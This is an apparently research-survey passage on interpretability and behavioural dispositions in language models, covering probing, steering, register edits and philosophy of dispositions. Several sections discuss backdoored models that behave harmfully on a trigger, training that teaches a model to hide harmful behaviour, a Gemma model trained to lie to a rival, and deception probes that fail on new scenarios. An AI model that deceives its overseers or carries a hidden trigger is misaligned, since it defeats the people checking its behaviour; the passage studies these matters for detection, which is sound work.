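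Liu and colleagues then looked for the positions where the first word matters. They held the rest of the text fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities under "First" and under "Okay" at every position. A tenth of the positions accounted for roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the total difference, and the model also attended more strongly to the first word at these positions. Blocking attention to the first word at the sensitive positions, fewer than a quarter of the total, shrank the gap in length between responses with the two openings by 51 to 96 per cent. Blocking it at every third position, sensitive or not, had less effect.

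The length of a chain of reasoning is a property of the whole output, and in these models it depends largely on occasional attention to one stored word. The results can be explained without an activation that stays on in between. This is a problem for predicting behaviour, because a researcher who measured activations at an arbitrary point during the reasoning might find little sign of the tendency to continue for another thousand tokens.

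### Whether models keep a running record

The cache and the text let a model keep a state, but the model may not use them that way. Tracking objects as they move seems to require such a state. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave language models short texts about seven boxes. In one, the apple starts in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. A watch then goes into Box 1, a jar comes out of Box 2, and the apple moves to Box 1. The model has to complete a sentence about what Box 1 contains, and the correct answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

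A person would probably keep a mental picture of the boxes and revise it after every sentence. If a model did the same, its activations at the end of the text should encode the location of every object. The researchers trained *global* probes to predict which box each object was in, and *local* probes to predict only whether an object was in the box that the final sentence is about, and applied both at the last token before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30 per cent accuracy on objects that the text had mentioned, where chance was about 12 per cent. The local probes reached nearly 90 per cent, where chance was 50 per cent.

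Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information from all the sentences at once, when the question makes clear which box matters. If it instead started from the initial contents of Box 1 and worked through the changes one by one in successive layers, a probe for the contents before the last change should succeed in earlier layers than a probe for the final contents. The first probe did not succeed earlier, however many changes there were. Probes also could not recover the contents of a box from the sentences that had just changed it.

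The researchers inferred a weakness in this method from the activations, then confirmed it in the model's answers. A sentence such as "Remove the hat from Box 0" seems to mark the hat as removed without tying the mark to Box 0. If the hat was in Box 3 all along, the instruction should change nothing. Yet CodeLlama-13B left the hat out in 84 per cent of such cases when completing a sentence about Box 3, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 per cent. When a text removed an object and later put it into another box, the smaller model wrongly omitted it in 62 per cent of cases and the larger one in only 1 per cent. The original test did not expose this fault because each object existed only once, so removing it from its box removed it from all of them.

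The mark on the hat is global in the sense that it affects answers about every box, but it does not record the boxes themselves. A broad effect on outputs can come from a representation that is too crude to distinguish the cases.

Linear probes would miss a record kept in a nonlinear form, and the models had to answer without writing down intermediate results. The finding also may not apply to tasks with different demands. OthelloGPT, the board-game model, does represent the whole board as a game proceeds. It has to predict a legal move at every turn, and the legal moves depend on the whole board. In the box texts, only one of the seven boxes matters. Tang and colleagues likewise point to evidence that models tend to compute only what their current goal requires.

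### Availability within a single pass

A representation can be available to many computations even if it lasts for only one pass through the network. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such representations in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes accessible brain activity as activity that a person can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The researchers compare the model with the brain only on these functions and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

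They began by looking for directions that represent things the model could put into words. A small change to an activation in the middle of the network alters the final vectors at the same token and at later ones. The *Jacobian* is the matrix that describes these alterations, number by number, for very small changes. It differs from text to text, so the researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand texts:

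J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that converts final vectors into scores for words yields one direction for each word in the vocabulary. An activation that lies far along the direction for "spider" would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to write "spider" now or later. The averaging should pick out concepts that the model is ready to express, even if it doesn't express them this time.

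To test availability, the researchers exchanged one concept for another and checked whether different computations all used the new one. In the prompt "the capital of France is" and similar prompts about France's language and continent, they swapped the activation's values along the directions for "France" and "China" and left the rest unchanged. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent, so each computation had used the replaced concept. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

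A success rate of 40 to 53 per cent is far from universal access, but it is high for an intervention that replaces one concept without using any information about the question. These representations also make up a small part of what the network computes, since combinations of a few of these word directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations.

Other experiments showed that a concept can be available to the model without being used for the current task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was just as detectable in the activations during the second task, but the writing did not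 depend on it. Presumably the network also represents the language in some other way, which the swap left intact. So reading a concept from these directions shows that the model could use it for many purposes, but not whether the model is using it for the current one.

The study provides much less evidence about persistence. In one experiment, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the strongest word in several layers, although nothing in the copied sentence concerned fruit. But the instruction was still in the context, so the network could have retrieved it again at each token. The swaps don't show persistence either, because the researchers applied them at every token position and so supplied the persistence themselves. They note that the brain's workspace is thought to depend on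 recurrent loops, whereas the information sharing they observed happens within a single pass. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to one token of the vocabulary.

### A test for updating

A swap from "France" to "China" changes the answer, but nothing afterwards requires the network to update the new value. A test of updating needs a value that changes by a known rule. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned language models with seven billion parameters on such a task. The model reads a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. Each state has two visible bits, which anyone can work out by counting the moves, and one hidden bit, which depends on their order.

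One version of the task uses the eight ways of turning and flipping a square, where turning and then flipping gives a different result from flipping and then turning. With one possible labelling of the eight states, three of the moves work like this:

- Q flips the first visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 1.
- T flips the second visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit is 1.
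- W flips the first visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 0.

If the visible bits start at 00 and the hidden bit at 0, Q followed by T leads to visible bits 11 and hidden bit 1. T followed by Q leads to the same visible bits but hidden bit 0, so only the hidden bit shows the order of the moves.

Now suppose that the model has just written the state 11 with hidden bit 1, and that the next move is Q. The researchers left the written text alone and edited the activation at the token for the hidden bit, in layer 12 of 28, so that it represented 0. They did this by adding the difference between the average activations for the two hidden values, restricted to a set of 16 directions that they had identified on separate data. The rule then determines what a model that computes from the edited value should write next:

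| Hidden bit in the activation | Next move | Correct next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unedited) | Q | 01, hidden bit 0 |
| 0 (edited) | Q | 01, hidden bit 1 |
| 0 (edited) | W | 01, hidden bit 0 |

In the square task, the model's next hidden bit agreed with the edited state in 91 per cent of cases. In a second version, which uses a different set of eight states called the quaternion group, it agreed in 80 per cent. Edits along random directions, or directions outside the chosen 16, produced agreement in about 2 per cent of cases. A second model, Mistral-7B, reached 93 and 94 per cent.

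These figures alone do not establish updating, because the edit might push the model towards writing a particular bit without affecting any computation. The researchers therefore kept the edited state and changed the move. In the example, Q should now lead to hidden bit 1 and W to hidden bit 0, so a fixed push towards 1 would be wrong for W. A fixed push would have produced no difference between the moves, but the model's prediction matched the move it was given more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion task and 68 in the square task.

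The model could also have got the right answer without updating anything, because an activation that represents a state might contain a trace of whatever came next in the text it was taken from. To test this, the researchers copied in an activation from a real run in which a different move had led to the opposite hidden bit. The model followed the current move in 80 per cent of the quaternion cases and 90 per cent of the square cases, and reproduced the continuation from the original run in the rest.

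Shih and colleagues call the edited value a *register*, the term for a small store inside a computer processor that a program reads and overwrites. The register exists because of how they trained the model. In another copy, fine-tuned on the same moves and final answers but without the intermediate states, the edit had no effect beyond chance. The hidden bit was perfectly readable in both copies, because it was the token written at that position, but only the copy trained with the intermediate states used it. The network carried out the update differently in the two versions of the task.

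When the model wrote the whole series of states by itself, the final answer agreed with the edited state in 72 per cent of the quaternion cases and 85 per cent of the square cases. Much of this persistence over several moves probably comes from the text rather than from a lasting internal value. Once the model has written the next state, the text reflects the edit, and later moves can start from there. The figures cover only runs in which the model had made no mistake before the edit, which were 46 per cent of runs in the quaternion task and 77 per cent in the square task.

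### Function vectors by the same standard

Shih and colleagues tested whether steering works like the edit to the register for *function vectors*, which are directions that stand for a task such as translating from English to Spanish. To make one, researchers give a model prompts with ten examples of the task, find the attention heads that contribute most to performing it, and average those heads' outputs at the last token. They can then add the vector to a prompt whose examples are useless because the pairs are shuffled, so that "dog" goes with the Spanish for "cat". The vector has worked if the model still translates correctly.

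A function vector for the quaternion task produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases, compared with 80 per cent for editing the register. Only about 6 to 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay within the register's 16 directions, so the two interventions mostly changed different things inside the network despite having similar effects on the output.

Ordinary language tasks have no register with a known rule, so the researchers tested something weaker. If steering puts the network into the condition in which it normally performs the task, the activation from a correct prompt should work as well when transplanted into a shuffled one. A function vector should also work when it is no larger than the natural difference between the two activations. They tested one task in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model, with 64 new prompts each. They measured how much each intervention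 raised the log probability of the right answer relative to that of an alternative, as a share of the gain from replacing the last token's activation in the chosen layer and every later one.

| Change at one layer of the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
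| Function vector, usual size | 54% | 82% |

The function vector had to be very large to work. At its usual size, it was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Size alone didn't explain the effect in Llama, where other directions of the same length did almost nothing or made performance worse. In Qwen, however, three other directions derived from real activations worked slightly better than the function vector, and a random one reached 18 per cent.

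Adding a large vector could still have a natural result if later layers turned it into a proper representation of the task. That representation would then remain after the vector was subtracted. The researchers tested two models on four tasks, adding the vector at its usual layer and subtracting it some layers later. When they subtracted it early, the task-specific effect disappeared. The effect survived only when they subtracted it in late layers, where unrelated directions of the same size also began to influence the answer. They found no sign that adding the vector early creates a task state that sustains itself.

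The comparison of sizes and the transplant rest on two combinations of model and task, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The results therefore show how steering can succeed, but not how often it does so this way. The failed transplant is also weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages. The intervention it was compared with also replaces the last activation, so it must reproduce the correct prompt's answer. A transplant at one layer leaves the shuffled examples in the cache, where every later layer can attend to the wrong pairs again, so the rest of the prompt can still affect the answer.

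## What a behavioural disposition is, and the argument from a feature to a disposition

A chat model that apologises whenever a user complains will probably do so again in a new conversation, even though its KV cache contains nothing from the previous one. The same weights process every complaint, so no activation has to persist between complaints. The tendency to apologise is a disposition, and a model can have dispositions even if it cannot keep a persistent state.

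Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, explains dispositions using brittle glass and a habitual smoker. A glass can be brittle without ever breaking, since calling it brittle means only that it would shatter if something struck it. A smoker is still a smoker while asleep or at a funeral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest definition of this kind, the *simple conditional analysis*, under which an object has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M were C to occur. Philosophers call C the stimulus condition and M the manifestation. For the apologetic model, C is a complaint and M is an apology.

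A disposition can therefore exist without appearing in behaviour. An extreme case is a model with a *backdoor*, which is trained to behave normally unless the prompt contains a particular trigger, and then to behave harmfully. *Functional Emotion Without Character* cites experiments from 2024 in which backdoors survived several kinds of further training, most persistently in the largest models. Training against the harmful behaviour could also teach a model to hide it. The paper concludes that a model's outputs in a sample of conditions do not uniquely identify its dispositions.

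Most words for a model's character cover many pairs of condition and manifestation. Ryle points out that Jane Austen had to show her heroine's pride in *Pride and Prejudice* through what the heroine did, said, thought and felt in many situations, because pride is not a tendency to do one particular thing. Sycophancy in a model may likewise include praising a bad poem, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and agreeing with whatever political views the user has mentioned.

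In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) calls such a cluster a *dispositional stereotype*. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will typically say so when asked, look there when they want one, and be surprised to find none. No single one of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them a person has, and the more central those are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that the person has the belief. On this view, a model that praises bad poems but corrects factual errors is partly sycophantic, and there may be no further fact about whether it is *really* sycophantic. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes also include dispositions to have conscious experiences, but a definition of behavioural dispositions can leave these out.

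### Packed glass and system prompts

According to the simple conditional analysis, a fragile glass in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, because it would not break if someone struck it. Most people would say that it is disposed to break, and that the packing protects it. The packing is a *mask*, meaning that it blocks the process by which a blow would break the glass but leaves the structure of the glass unchanged.

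A system prompt, the text that a company places before the user's first message, can mask a model's disposition in the same way. Suppose a model flatters people who show it their writing, and a company adds an instruction to criticise all writing bluntly. The replies become blunt, but the weights don't change, and the flattery returns when the company deletes the instruction. Someone who tested the model only with the instruction in place would conclude that it does not flatter.

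Not everyone accepts that masks refute the simple analysis. According to the encyclopedia, Choi and Gundersen hold that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Both descriptions are useful for language models, because one applies to the product, which includes the system prompt, and the other to the model alone. The product is disposed to be blunt, while the model alone is disposed to flatter. A customer may care only about the product, but anyone who builds another product on the same model needs to know about the model's disposition.

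A prompt can also produce behaviour for which the model has no disposition of its own. In David Lewis's example of such *mimicking*, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot hates the sound so much that he would tear the dish apart if he heard it. The dish would break if struck, yet it isn't fragile. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a comparable difference between prompting and training. Models prompted to be paranoid treated paranoia as a task to perform, and interrupted the performance with safety disclaimers. Fine-tuned models showed the paranoid bias as their ordinary way of responding. In the case of depression, a model trained to predict maladaptive actions also wrote about fatigue, failure and hopelessness in unrelated contexts, although its training did not explicitly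 cover feelings. This spread is better evidence of a disposition than the absence of disclaimers, because a model could learn to omit disclaimers without changing in any other way.

How much of a model's behaviour comes from the prompt rather than the model depends on the behaviour and the prompts. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing how well models' behaviour fits a set of values, includes a test of five models with five prompts each, such as a utilitarian and a corporate one. The prompts accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in scores and the models for the other 21 per cent. The researchers take the 21 per cent as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts. That figure may overstate such dispositions, because effects specific to one combination of prompt and model have no separate share. Some of the 21 per cent could come from a model that differs from the others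 only when prompted to act as a Taoist. With milder prompts, the models' share would probably have been larger.

A less familiar problem is the *fink*, which changes an object's disposition at the moment of the test. The standard example is a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. An ordinary prompt cannot change the dispositions of a model whose weights stay fixed. But a company could build a fink into its product by sending every suspicious request to a different, more careful model. An outside tester would then learn nothing about how the original model handles such requests.

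Some failures to behave as expected count against a disposition, while others can be excused. Schwitzgebel imagines Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to admit it to a guest. Joe's failure is excused because it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances, and he would still go to the fridge if he wanted a beer. If Joe understood the question and denied having beer when he had no reason to conceal it, we would expect him to depart from the stereotype for that belief in other ways too. Schwitzgebel doubts that any general rule can separate the two kinds of case. Researchers studying a model can avoid part of this difficulty by stating which prompts and settings a claim about its disposition covers.

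### What a disposition rests on

A glass is fragile because of its microscopic structure, which philosophers call the *causal basis* of its fragility. The encyclopedia quotes Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, who define the basis as the property that, together with the stimulus, is sufficient to cause the manifestation. If the disposition is probabilistic, the basis is sufficient for the relevant *chance* of the manifestation. This probabilistic version suits language models, because the weights and the text together determine the probability of every possible next token.

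Philosophers disagree about whether every disposition needs a separate basis; an electron's charge, for instance, may not have one. A neural network's dispositions have their basis in its weights, which researchers can inspect. But citing all the weights as the basis of a model's flattery explains very little, because they are equally the basis of its arithmetic. Interpretability researchers would like to show that one feature is part of the basis for one disposition. Strictly, the lasting basis is the weights that compute the feature and the weights that respond to it. The feature's activation connects the two on a particular occasion.

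Ryle thought that the search for a hidden basis was largely a mistake. He compared a statement such as "John knows French" to a ticket that permits certain inferences, for example that John will understand a telegram in French. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle's main argument is that people often know that a wire conducts electricity without having found any hidden process, and that finding one would only entitle them to predictions they were already making.

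This argument is weaker for language models than for telegrams. People often want to predict what a model will do in situations where no one has observed it, and if the model has a backdoor, its observed behaviour may be thoroughly misleading. Knowing the basis might allow predictions about these situations that the record of behaviour doesn't support. Behavioural evidence is still necessary, because only behaviour can show that a pattern of activations should be called "flattery". Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match internal features to beliefs or desires are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour.

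A related dispute is whether a belief is a disposition or the basis of that disposition. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, holds that facts about belief depend on actual and potential behaviour and experience, not on deep architecture. The opposing view, which *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) describes as a "deep" account, identifies a belief with whatever causes the surface pattern. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that defenders of deep accounts must specify which representations cause which behaviour. Researchers can at least investigate this in a neural network without first settling the dispute, since a feature can be part of the basis of a disposition without being the disposition.

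Researchers can also identify a disposition from a model's behaviour alone, without looking inside it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's different outputs fit a single underlying set of beliefs. Describing early language models in terms of beliefs was not especially useful, but highly capable ones behave coherently enough for such descriptions to predict what they do. This coherence does not show which internal features, if any, produce it.

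### States, moods and dispositions

Philosophers contrast a disposition with an *occurrent* state, which is going on at a particular time. Ryle gives the example of a man who has been vexed for weeks by someone's criticism. He also eats, conducts his business and plays games, so he is not having resentful thoughts at every moment. But he is prone to relapse into them, and he keeps returning to the injustice.

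In a transformer, a feature's activation at one token is occurrent, meaning that it happens at a particular moment. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a chronic emotion signal in Claude and did not find one. Ryle's vexed man would not show such a signal either, so their result is compatible with Claude having a disposition to return to an emotion whenever the text touches on it.

Ryle treats moods as short-term tendencies. A person can be melancholy today without being a melancholic person, and while the mood lasts it affects most of what the person does. A conversation can put a model into something like a mood. An angry exchange near the beginning might make all later replies curt, because the exchange stays in the context and the model can attend to it when generating each new token. This temporary disposition belongs to the model together with that conversation, and it ends when the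 conversation does. The trained model's dispositions carry over to every new conversation because they come from its weights.

### Measuring a disposition

Manley and Wasserman proposed an analysis of dispositions that researchers can turn into a measurement. On their account, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. The encyclopedia presents this account as a response to masks and finks. A glass wrapped in packing is still fragile because it would break in enough other cases where something strikes it. On this account, one glass can also be more fragile than another.

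Critics reply that there are infinitely many possible cases, and that nobody has said how to compare the sizes of infinite sets or how much weight each case should get. For a language model, a researcher can choose a family of situations C and state how to draw prompts from it. Each prompt x includes any system prompt and earlier conversation. If P(b | x) is the probability that the model's reply to x shows behaviour b, the strength of the disposition is

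D(b, C) = average over x in C of P(b | x)

The researcher can estimate this by drawing many prompts, sampling several replies to each, and counting how many show the behaviour. The result applies only to the chosen family of prompts. A mask appears as a large difference between two families that are identical except for the system prompt. A backdoor appears only if the family contains the trigger.

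To find out whether a feature matters, researchers intervene on it and measure again. The *shift* is the difference that the intervention makes:

shift(b, C) = D(b, C) with the intervention − D(b, C) without it

An average over all situations can hide how the effect varies between them. The following invented numbers are the percentages of replies that contain flattery in five families of situations, for an unaltered model and under two interventions.

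| Family of situations | Unaltered | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User shares a poem | 30 | 42 | 90 |
| User shares a business plan | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| User disputes a fact | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| User states a political opinion | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| User submits computer code | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| Average | 20 | 32 | 32 |

Both interventions raise the average by 12 percentage points. A makes the model somewhat more flattering everywhere, while B makes it flatter nearly every poet and nobody else. *Breadth* is the share of families in which the shift, up or down, reaches a stated minimum. With a minimum of 5 points, A's breadth is five out of five and B's is one out of five. With a minimum of 15 points, A's breadth falls to zero and B's stays the same, so a breadth figure means little without the minimum.

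Small shifts are also hard to measure. With 100 independent replies per family in each condition, the standard error of a change from 20 to 32 per cent is about 6 points, so a researcher could easily miss the change in one or two families. With 1,000 replies, it falls to about 2 points. A study with few replies will therefore tend to find strong effects confined to a few families and overlook weak effects spread across many.

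The families in the table all concern flattery, but a researcher can extend the measure by adding families for other behaviours, such as refusing a request or admitting uncertainty, and counting those that shift too. The choice of families strongly affects the result, because B would have looked broad if the table had used five kinds of poem as its families.

*Durability* is the part of the shift that remains when the intervention stops:

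durability = shift after the intervention ÷ shift during it

Durability depends on where the researcher measures it. Suppose steering raises flattery by 12 points, and after steering stops, flattery is still 3 points above normal later in the same conversation. Durability is then 3/12, or 0.25, but those 3 points may come entirely from the flattering text the model has already written. In a new conversation without steering, durability will be zero, because steering doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning does change them, so its effect can last through any number of new conversations.

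### The argument from a feature to a disposition

Suppose that researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that they call the flattery feature. To show that it helps to explain the model's general tendency to flatter, they could argue from five premises:

1. Researchers can read the feature from the model's activations (the subject of *Probing: what reading a feature shows*).
2. The behaviour depends on the feature, so that removing it makes the behaviour less likely (*Ablation: what removing a feature shows*).
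3. Changing the feature is enough to change the behaviour (*Steering: what adding a feature shows*).
4. The change extends across different situations and behaviours (*How far one steered feature reaches into other behaviours*).
5. The trained model is stably inclined to activate the feature (*How training ties features to lasting dispositions*).

Therefore the feature is part of the basis of a system-wide disposition.

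The premises support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Removing a feature and adding it may affect the output through different mechanisms, and a very large addition, like the function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested, may work through a mechanism that the model never uses without intervention. The argument is much stronger if all five premises hold for the same feature and behaviours, and if the interventions stay within the range of values that the feature normally takes.

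It also matters which premise fails, because in most cases something weaker than the conclusion would still be true.

If researchers cannot read the feature but everything else holds, they have found a part of the network that affects flattery without knowing what it represents. It may well be part of the basis of the disposition, but they cannot monitor it during a conversation and would need indirect evidence that the model tends to activate it.

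Suppose instead that the model flatters just as much after researchers remove the feature. Its ordinary flattery may never have involved the feature, even though adding the feature increases flattery. Or the model may have two routes to flattery, one starting from signs that the user wants praise and the other from a habit of opening replies with a compliment, either of which is enough on its own. Then the feature is still part of the basis of the disposition. Removing both routes at once would distinguish the two cases.

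A feature can also be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it. A model has to represent that the user has shared a poem before it can flatter the user about the poem. Removing that representation would prevent this kind of flattery, but adding it to other conversations would only make the model talk about poems. The feature only enables the flattery, so calling it the flattery feature would be a mistake.

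When the effect is real but narrow, as with intervention B, the feature may be part of the basis of a disposition to flatter poets. That is still a disposition, but it doesn't support predictions about how the model will respond to a business plan or a false claim.

The last possibility is that steering with the feature makes the model flatter everyone, but the trained model rarely activates the feature unaided. The experiment would then show only what the model does when a researcher intervenes on it, just as the styrofoam dish breaks because the man tears it up.

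## Probing: what reading a feature shows

Premise 1 of the argument says that researchers can read the feature from the model's activations. The usual instrument is a *linear probe*. For a property that is either present or absent, it computes

P(property present | x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is an activation, w is a list with one weight for each number in x, and b is an offset. The function σ converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. With more than two possible answers, a softmax replaces σ, as in the 15-emotion probe that Sofroniew and colleagues used to look for a lasting mood. The weights w define a direction, so training a probe is another way to find one, besides taking the difference of means.

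In the invented network with two-number activations, the politeness direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the midpoint between the groups was 3.9. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3.9, the average polite request (4, 5) has a score of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. The borderline request (3, 3) has a score of 0.3 and a probability of 0.57.

To train a probe, researchers record activations for N examples, label each with y = 1 or y = 0, and look for the w and b that minimise

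−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where p is the probe's probability for that example. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part, with strength λ, penalises large weights, so that the probe is less able to fit accidents of the training examples. The language model itself doesn't change.

Researchers then test the probe on *held-out* examples, which they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. Many studies instead report the *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ordering gives 1, and a reversed ordering gives 0.

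High held-out accuracy shows that the probe did more than memorise its training examples. But the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so any peculiarity of that source helps the probe on both. Chance accuracy is also often too weak a baseline. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes to predict tokens that a model has yet to write, and compares the probes with a baseline that uses only token frequency.

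### How a good score can mislead

A probe can perform well because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem using ELMo, a language network from before the current generation of models. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. For comparison, they made up a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary has a tag drawn at random, and "dog", say, always has tag 17. No network could have learned these tags from language, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

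selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent on the real task but 92.8 on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its high accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

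*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives high selectivity too much weight in taking it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights, so control-task accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Random tags also test only for memorisation, so a probe can be highly selective while reading another property that correlates with the intended one.

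Researchers can design a control for a rival explanation they have thought of. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted success from activations at different positions in a chain of reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on data in which they had shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

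*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a clear case of a probe picking up a correlate. In the experiment, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, which the model should tell to an ally and flip for a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so the labels cannot determine which of the two the probe will read. With rivals, the two are always opposite.

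Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, the truth probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the bit appears in the prompt, it may have detected a retained copy of the input. Even with these caveats, the first probe's score is not evidence that the truth was missing from the activations.

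In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, so held-out accuracy did not distinguish them. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Probes also fail on less artificial data, though less severely. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B as it processed true statements, after a system prompt told it to be honest or deceptive. The probed words were identical in both conditions. Three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out statements. The best probe scored 0.992 on a small set of new scenarios built in the same way, but only 0.706 on scenarios where the model plays a character with a reason to lie and the honest and deceptive answers use different words. A probe for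 high-stakes situations fell from 0.993 on synthetic messages to 0.774 on real conversations.

The model's small size may partly explain the weaker result. Bajwa and Poesio note that earlier researchers got 0.964 on the role-playing scenarios with a similar probe on a model nearly nine times as large.

### Readable but not in control

Even a probe that reads exactly the intended property doesn't establish premise 2, that the behaviour depends on the feature, because later layers may not use the information. Three studies from 2026 compare what a probe can read with what changes the model's behaviour, and they find different kinds of mismatch.

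Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, started from the finding that people tend to take more risk while a loss is still open, such as when they hold shares that have fallen, and less once they have settled it. They wrote matched pairs of prompts, one with an open outcome and one with a closed outcome, and computed a difference-of-means direction from 756 pairs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. In 91.1 per cent of another 756 pairs, the closed version lay further along the direction. On prompts that asked the model to make a risky choice, the figure was 80.6 per cent.

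The model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Across all prompts, a reading one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84 francs larger. Most of this association came from differences between the prompts, such as their subject and the sums involved. With these held constant, the difference fell to 5 francs, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Within matched pairs, the difference in reading had a correlation of 0.07 with the difference in wager and 0.00 with the difference in risk level.

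Steering along the direction did no better. At every strength, the median change in both choices was zero. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when the researchers steered towards "closed" and by 12 francs when they steered towards "open".

The failure to steer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers intervened at only one layer and one token. When they asked the model whether each outcome was open or closed, steering towards "closed" raised the share of "closed" answers only from 14 to 20 per cent. Some prompts in this check repeated their instructions, but the result suggests that steering barely changed the judgement it was meant to change. The correlations within pairs don't have this problem. There may also have been nothing for the feature to control, because the human pattern did not appear reliably across the 25 models whose choices the researchers recorded without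 steering.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt demanding JSON and a user demanding plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of these trials. A probe of the activations at the last token before the reply predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes) of 97 per cent. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 80 per cent, so the activations contained information beyond these facts about the prompt.

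The researchers computed directions in three ways, and the results were far from parallel. The most accurate method corrects the difference of means for how much the activations vary:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two outcomes and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activation vary, separately and together. The cosine between this direction and the plain difference of means averaged 0.02, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

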